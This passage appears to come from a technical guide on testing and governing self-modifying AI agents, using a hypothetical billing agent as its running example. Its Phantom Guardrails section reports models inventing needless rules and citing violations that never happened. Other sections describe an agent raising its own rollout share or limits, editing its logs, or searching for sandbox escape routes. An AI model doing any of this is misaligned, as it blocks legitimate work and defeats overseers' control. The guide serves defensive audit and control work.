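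Ren and colleagues also ran two systems that choose versions by their scores. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* reached 86.7% at a cost of $45, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by how well its descendants do, reached 88.3% for $30. Both had used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches. On the other two benchmarks, neither moved more than about a point from the starting score, while ELITE gained nine points on one and five on the other. This looks like overfitting by the two rivals, but the benchmarks probably explain some of it, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere even though its search never used a score.

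SIFT's judge doesn't see benchmark tasks or results. It reads the code of two agents and picks the better one. A new version first has to get through four easy tasks, and the judge then compares it with up to ten strong earlier versions. SIFT combines the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The resulting ranks help determine which versions SIFT develops further and which it tests first. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a test on 50 tasks costs $6. The same search reached 29.8% on the programming exercises without a judge, compared with the 35.1% in the table with one. Three further runs with a judge ended between 32.0% and 35.6%.

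On the command-line tasks, the agent the judge ranked highest solved 18 of the 50 search tasks, one fewer than the top scorer, but it averaged 32.7 of the 89 tasks in the full runs. The judge had found faults in the top scorer's code: its new verification step was off by default, and its rewritten shell started afresh on every call, although it was described as remembering earlier commands. There was only one search per condition, so chance may have contributed to this result. Still, SIFT's judge ranked agents much better from complete files than from diffs alone (a rank correlation of 0.68 with the test scores, against 0.40), which is relevant to teams that use a model as reviewer.

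SkillOpt-Lite improves a skill document, the written guidance that an agent follows for one type of task. A coding agent reads the records of recent runs, looks for failures common to several of them, and makes a small edit. The edited document becomes the active version if it beats the current one on the validation tasks. The system also saves the best version so far in a separate file, and replaces it only when a new version scores higher. In a pilot without validation, one edit left an agent worse at spreadsheet tasks than it was at the start.

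Shen and colleagues justify the validation step with an error margin proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of validation tasks and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. That margin holds for one version chosen in advance. If the best of k versions is chosen instead, the standard correction replaces 1/δ with k/δ, which widens the margin by about a third for ten versions and δ = 5%. Small validation sets are a bigger problem. Two of the benchmarks originally had only 10 to 20 validation tasks, so one task could change the score by five points or more. Shen and colleagues enlarged both sets.

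HarnessOpt, an extension to harness code, adds a compile check, a smoke test on five tasks and a "dead band", a minimum gain that depends on the number of validation tasks. An edit with a smaller gain can still pass if secondary measures improve, which gives it a second way to pass by chance. HarnessOpt uses Git to undo the edits it rejects. On a spreadsheet benchmark, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 66% to 78%.

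A stored record score can also be high by luck, which may lead the billing team to reject real improvements for a long time. The team should rerun the current version alongside each serious candidate. It could combine ideas from all three systems by using ELITE's checks to remove broken candidates, a judge to decide which of the others to test, and a comparison with the current version on validation tickets. It would then test only the winner on the fresh tickets.

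### Restrictions that nobody needed

An optimiser can also make an agent too cautious. For example, if it detects two refunds to one customer on the same day, it might add a rule forbidding the second. That rule would also block a valid refund to a customer who had returned two separate orders.

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models add rules for failures that never happened. They used a simple board game in which a program could check whether each move was legal. Five models read records of games and could add guards to the player's harness, including one against a violation that never occurred in those records. The instructions described the games as failing, although every move was legal. When some games repeated a square, the models added the unnecessary guard in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that didn't exist. They never added it when no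 game repeated a square.

Eleven of the 15 cases came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the 25% rate doesn't describe models in general. Removing the assumption of failures from the instructions also stopped the invention, as did adding one sentence to say that the list of rules was complete.

Those 15 cases were single proposals. To find out which guards would last, Wang and colleagues ran a four-round loop that could add guards but never remove them. When the gate accepted any change that didn't lower the score, 11 of 60 runs had the unnecessary guard by the end. When the gate required a higher score and some failures were real, the loop still added the guard twice, bundled with useful fixes. When the optimiser had to cite a failure that the program could confirm, the loop never added the guard, and all 60 runs still adopted the useful fixes.

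The guard never blocked a legal move, so the experiment shows how an unnecessary rule gets added but doesn't measure the harm it can do. In the billing system, the rule against two refunds in one day could do harm without lowering the test score if no test ticket includes two legitimate refunds on the same day.

A gate for new restrictions should therefore require the ticket that prompted the rule and rerun it to confirm the failure. It should also try legitimate requests that come close to breaking the rule, and test bundled edits one at a time. Some rules, such as a cap on the size of a single refund, make sense before anything has gone wrong. A person can approve these based on a written reason, but the rules still need to be tested with legitimate requests.

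### Releasing the new version in stages

Test tickets can't cover everything customers will ask. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays recorded cases before it makes a rule permanent, and acknowledges that this replay can't detect damage to behaviour those cases never exercised. After a dry run, the new version should therefore start with a small share of real work. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), whose case study is robots and other embodied agents, similarly treats each new version as a candidate for deployment instead of an immediate replacement.

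If the company handles 10,000 tickets a month, a 5% share is 500 tickets. The team should randomly assign customers rather than individual tickets, so that a customer with two open tickets gets the same version for both. The old version handles the remaining tickets over the same period, which keeps the comparison fair if, for example, a price rise brings in a wave of complaints. A program outside the agent has to control the share, because an agent that could raise its own share could release itself to all customers.

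The release also has to last long enough for problems to appear. Suppose the new version mishandles one ticket in 200. The chance of at least one such ticket among the first 100 is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

and among 500 it is about 92%. At a 5% share, a single day brings about 17 tickets, enough to reveal a version that crashes constantly but little else. Even 500 tickets without a fault only rule out fault rates above roughly 0.6%. Some faults also take weeks to surface, because customers may not notice a wrong refund until they check their bank statements. Zhou and colleagues describe the trade-off for agent updates generally: waiting allows broader validation but delays the benefit.

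Monitoring needs different triggers for different problems. One payment that bypasses the verifier should stop the release at once. Resolution rates, costs and reopened tickets vary from day to day, so one bad morning should not stop it. If the team tests for a significant difference after every batch of tickets, a harmless change has about a 19% chance of appearing significant at the 5% level at least once in ten tests. It is better to set the test dates and thresholds in advance. If the first stage goes well, the new version's share of tickets can rise to perhaps 25% and then to 100%, with the old version still ready to run.

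Code that an agent writes and keeps for later tickets needs the same treatment. *Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) proposes HarnessMutation, a framework in which code that persists in an agent's runtime may change only under four constraints: validation checks, traceable execution, performance evaluation and automatic rollback on failure.

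For example, the billing agent might revise its own script for converting currencies. Validation would run the script's tests, and the trace would record which tickets used the revised script. If the performance check then showed an increase in wrong refunds, the system would restore the earlier script, and the team could use the trace to find the affected customers.

HarnessMutation is a proposal, so it is useful as a list of what a release system needs but isn't evidence that automatic rollback works on live tasks. ELITE and HarnessOpt demonstrated parts of it by keeping or restoring the earlier version when a candidate failed, but only during benchmark searches, where no customer depended on the result. In practice, defining failure is the difficult part, because automatic rollback responds only to what the monitoring measures.

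Returning to an accepted version can usually be automatic, but some releases need human review. In *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the agent modifies the harness, tests each change in isolation and passes risky changes to people.

### What rollback can and can't restore

Rollback restores the last accepted version of code or configuration, which is only possible if someone saved it. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that the changed state usually doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the earlier one. If an edit raises a call limit from 20 to 60, the new file contains only the 60. The paper describes the recovered state as

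ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), R)

where s is the original state and m(s) the state after the change. The record w(s), which the system makes beforehand, holds the old values and notes which settings existed at all. R lists what the change created along the way, such as open connections, and u is the undo program. The note about which settings existed matters because undoing a new setting means deleting it, and an empty value might have a different effect.

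For the billing agent, a complete snapshot includes the prompts, tools, execution graph, package versions and model version. The team also has to check that the old version can read anything the new one has written. If the new version stored dates in a different format, the old one may fail on every ticket the new one updated. The team also has to decide what to do with half-finished tickets, since restarting one from the beginning could issue the same refund twice.

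Restoring the agent doesn't undo what it did while it was running. If it deleted invoices, only a separate backup can bring them back, and the agent must not be able to delete that backup. Once a customer has read a message, the company can only send a correction, and the customer may already have acted on the original. It therefore makes sense to hold outgoing messages for a few minutes during the early stages of a release, so that a monitor or a person can stop them.

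Reversing a change doesn't make a leaked password secret again, so the team has to replace it and check what anyone did with it in the meantime. Leaked customer details can't be replaced in the same way. Any new accounts, keys or permissions that the bad version created also remain active until someone revokes them.

Memories are easy to overlook during a rollback because they often sit outside the code repository. Suppose the bad version stored the lesson "refunds under $50 don't need checking". After the rollback, the old version reads that lesson and may skip the check too. Restoring the whole memory from before the release would remove the lesson, but would also erase useful facts, such as a customer's new address. The harness should label every memory with the version that wrote it and the ticket it came from. It can then set aside everything the bad version wrote, and any later summaries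 that drew on those entries, until a person or a test has checked them.

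## Checking that the controls work

To judge an agent's controls adequate, an auditor needs to see someone attempt a forbidden action and fail. Suppose the billing company gives the auditor a 30-page policy for its agent and a log of 2,000 tickets that the agent closed without an incident. The policy shows only what the company intended. The log would look the same if the sandbox had been off all year, provided the agent never tried anything the sandbox would have blocked.

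### When the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab offers agents that run as "flows" on build machines called runners, and it uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime to contain them. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox is missing or can't start, the flow by default runs without one and leaves a warning in the job log. The customer's network rules then have no effect, and the flow can reach any address that the runner can.

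By default, GitLab fails open, meaning that flows keep running when a protection is missing. A group owner or administrator can tick a box to make GitLab fail closed, so that the job stops with an error instead. Individual projects can't turn this requirement off.

Even with the box ticked, GitLab checks only for a command with the right name. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program that command starts, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation there. The setup script also runs outside the sandbox, and GitLab warns that it can access the token of the user who started the flow. For jobs that may run without a sandbox, GitLab suggests limiting network traffic on the runner, for example with a firewall.

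Enforcing a sandbox can cause outages. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident on 3 June in which a configuration change conflicted with the sandbox's network proxy. Projects with the default setup couldn't start flows while the sandbox was on. For the billing agent, delayed tickets are still better than running it without a sandbox where it can reach customer records. But somebody will want to turn off the sandbox requirement during an outage, so the company should decide beforehand who may do that.

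A rule can also apply in one mode and not in another. GitLab lets an administrator set a tool to "Always Deny" but doesn't enforce such rules for flows on runners, as its *Agent tool governance* explains. Its command-line tool automatically approves every tool call in headless mode, according to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*. An auditor who read only the rule would wrongly conclude that no agent could use the denied tool.

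### Drills and their expected results

A drill tests a control by attempting a small, harmless violation. A short script should make the attempt, because a model might refuse and leave the sandbox untested. The script has to use the same route, account and settings as the agent.

| Control | Drill | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | Create an empty file outside the project folder | The write fails, and the file doesn't exist on the host |
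| Network isolation | Contact a test server that the team owns but hasn't put on the allowlist | The connection fails, and the server's log shows no visit |
| Failing closed | Start a run from an image without the sandbox program | The job stops before the agent starts |
| Acceptance tests | Submit a patch that changes `>` to `>=` in `late_fee` | The test for exactly 30 days fails, and the gate refuses the patch |
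| Permission scope | Edit a harmless label in a protected settings file | The edit fails, the file's hash stays the same, and someone receives an alert |
| Run budget | Allow three model calls on a test ticket that needs ten | The proxy refuses the fourth call, and the ticket goes to a person |
| Rollback | Release a version with nothing changed but its label, then reverse it | Every server reports the old label within the time limit, and the old version completes a test ticket |

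A drill that attempts a forbidden connection can appear to succeed only because the test server is down, so the team should first check that it can reach the server from outside the sandbox. A file drill can appear to fail even when the sandbox is working, because some sandboxes give a command its own temporary folder. The write succeeds there but never reaches the host, so the team has to look for the file on the host itself.

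The team should repeat the file and network drills through every route the agent can act through, including the file editor, hooks, tool servers and setup scripts, and in every mode the agent uses. A sandbox that covers only shell commands will pass the drills run through the shell but fail some of the others.

The seeded fault tests the whole gate, including whether a failing test blocks the merge, whereas mutation testing measures only the test suite. The team should submit the patch on a branch that can't deploy, in case the gate accepts it, and then submit a second patch that deletes the 30-day test to check whether the gate blocks that too.

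An agent may be able to change a protected setting directly or by proposing a change that someone merges. GitLab recommends blocking direct pushes to the main branch and requiring named owners to approve changes to the agent's configuration file. A drill should therefore try a direct push, a merge without the owners' approval, and an approval from the agent's own account. The list of protected files may also be incomplete. In GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, a contributor noted that the agent could overwrite the sandbox's own settings file. Overwriting it wouldn't have changed a sandbox already running, and according to GitLab's current documentation, the file is in a write-protected folder.

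The budget drill should include a sub-agent, because its calls must also count toward the budget. The drill should also stop the agent partway through an operation, such as after it issues a refund but before it records it. If the agent refunds the customer again when the ticket is restarted, recovery has failed even though the limit worked. To test the search budget, the optimiser can request two evaluations when it has one left, and the evaluator should run only one.

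The rollback test should start timing when the fault appears, because noticing the fault may take longer than restoring the old version. At 10,000 tickets a month, the billing agent handles about 14 an hour, so a three-hour recovery after a full release exposes about 42 tickets to the fault. The company can set the time limit for recovery by deciding how many wrong refunds it could correct by hand.

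A product update can undo a control, so the team should repeat the drills after each update. In *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, a single unconfirmed report, a user of the code editor Cursor says that an update removed the setting that made the agent ask for confirmation. A drill would show within a minute whether the agent still asks.

US agencies advise replaying the agent's actions after an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught them, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The replay tests the route the agent took but not others it might have found.

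### Records an auditor should ask for

An auditor of the billing agent should ask for:

- the live configuration with its hash, and the last approved version
- for each change, the diff, the proposer, the approver, the test results and every failed attempt
- for each run, the version of the agent, the person it acted for, and whether the sandbox started
- blocked actions and rejected tool calls
- metered spending, along with the model provider's bill
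- drill results, including failures, repairs and rollback times

It is better for an auditor to pick settings from the live system and trace each one back to its approval than to start from the list of approvals and check that each change is in place. An auditor who starts from the approvals will never find a change that nobody approved.

Some records are useful mainly when compared with others. If the provider's bill is $1,700 and the meter shows $1,200, some calls are probably bypassing the proxy. If a log shows no blocked actions for six months, the agent may have behaved well, or the control or the logging may have stopped working. Checking the log for past drills helps distinguish these cases, since each drill should have left an entry.

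The records should also distinguish the agent from the person who started it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the software company KloudStax, recommends giving each agent its own identity and attaching a person's identity when the agent acts for them. If the agent uses a developer's login, nobody can tell their actions apart. A credential proxy causes a similar problem if all agents share one credential behind it.

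An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence, so a program outside its sandbox has to write and store the log. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an entry changes its hash and every later hash. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the chain, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the agent and its administrators can't alter. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether a company could prove that nobody tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering.

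### What a clean series of trials shows

If a control fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger n, 3/n is a good approximation. A single clean drill rules out very little statistically, though it shows the control was on and worked in that case.

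The trials have to be independent and representative. A sandbox usually follows fixed rules, so attempting the same write 60 times on one machine provides little more evidence than attempting it once. If one of the company's 20 runners lacks a working sandbox, 60 trials on a good runner will never reveal it. If each trial uses a runner chosen at random, the chance of missing the faulty one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Trials should also randomly vary the tool, folder, destination and mode, roughly in proportion to how often the agent uses each.

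### Why the bound fails against a searching agent

The bound describes how often the control fails on cases like those in the trials. It may not hold for an agent that looks for a way around the control, because the agent can choose cases unlike those in the trials.

Suppose an agent could try 1,000 routes out of the sandbox and one is open. A test of 60 randomly chosen routes has a 94% chance of missing it. The calculated upper bound of 5% on the share of open routes would then be correct, since the true share is 0.1%. But an agent that tries every route will get out, and one that can reason about the routes may need only a few attempts. InfoQ (2026) makes this point about approved services such as package registries, which an agent can study for unintended uses.

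An optimiser that scores 400 candidates is also searching, and may find an escape route even if escape is not its objective. Random drills also can't account for a model update that makes the agent better at finding such routes.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies now have to use for AI. The three agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They recommend having people and AI systems red-team the controls before use, but using AI systems only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

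A red team should have the agent's tools and at least as much time as the agent will have. If the team finds nothing, the company can report how hard the team tried, but it can't calculate a failure rate from the result. Removing what an attacker would look for gives better assurance. For example, an agent can't find a production password, however long it searches, if the sandbox doesn't hold one and nothing reachable from the sandbox will supply one.

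The agencies also recommend planting canaries to reveal when an agent has left its boundary. For example, the billing team could leave a fake access key outside the sandbox and set an alarm for any use of it. The alarm works however the agent got out, but only if the agent tries the key.

### Legal duties

Neither US nor EU law has a general rule that a company must sandbox its coding agent, but broader security laws can still apply to the billing system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is probably the most relevant if it covers the customers' data. Article 32 requires security measures suited to the risk. Where appropriate, these include the ability to restore access to data promptly after an incident and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The article doesn't mention agents, but a regulator could ask for evidence such as drill results and rollback times.

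The EU AI Act has limited relevance here. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, part of the vendor's risk framework, links self-modification to Article 15(5) of the Act. That paragraph applies to high-risk systems, which include many uses in hiring and credit scoring but probably not ordinary billing. The duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 15(5) also concerns unauthorised outsiders who alter a system, so an agent that raises its own call limit without any attacker doesn't fit. Article 15(4) addresses systems that keep learning after release, but it focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later operation.

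US federal agencies have a more direct duty. Under federal information-security law, they have to select controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, for their ordinary systems. Two of those controls correspond closely to a gate and a permission scope:

- CM-3, configuration change control, requires the organisation to decide which changes need control, review them for their effect on security, and record the decisions.
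- CM-5, access restrictions for change, requires it to define and enforce who may make changes.

Both controls are broad enough to cover an agent's edits, but neither addresses an agent that changes the system enforcing the controls. NIST plans overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, for single agents and groups of agents. As of early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a draft outline for predictive AI but none for agents.

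### Contracts and advice

A private company can also take on these duties by contract. A supplier that runs a system for a federal agency will usually have to follow SP 800-53. If the billing system handles payment cards, the company's agreement with its bank will normally require it to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Under PCI DSS, changes to production systems need documented approval, testing and a way to return to a secure state. Customers and insurers may ask for other certifications. Pillar Security maps self-modification to controls in ISO's standard for managing AI and in the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, but both are voluntary unless a contract requires them.

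OWASP, a security nonprofit, describes its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as guidance and credits more than 100 contributors. The list isn't binding by itself. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises one of the risks, ASI05, as agents running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. SC Media reports that OWASP's countermeasures include strict allowlists, sandboxed execution and rapid kill switches. The security company Aikido highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. None of the ten headings mentions self-modification.

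The agencies' key practices are voluntary too. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and others to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, but the agencies say the practices aren't legal or compliance guidance.

Under the practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action caused by prompt injection doesn't count as uninstructed. If the billing company tells an optimiser to raise the score and leaves the call limit editable, raising the limit may not violate any policy, so it is unclear whether that edit would count as a control incident. None of the ten practices explains how to decide whether an agent's edit to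 itself is acceptable.

NIST is working on more guidance. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles from October 2026, including minimal, revocable access and a record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them, and a practical guide is still to come. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance and may revise its advice on logs.

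Pillar Security gives the most specific advice on agents that modify themselves. It recommends write-protecting their code and configuration, verifying that neither has changed, requiring approval for each change, and blocking self-modification at run time. An optimiser can still submit proposed changes to a gate between runs.
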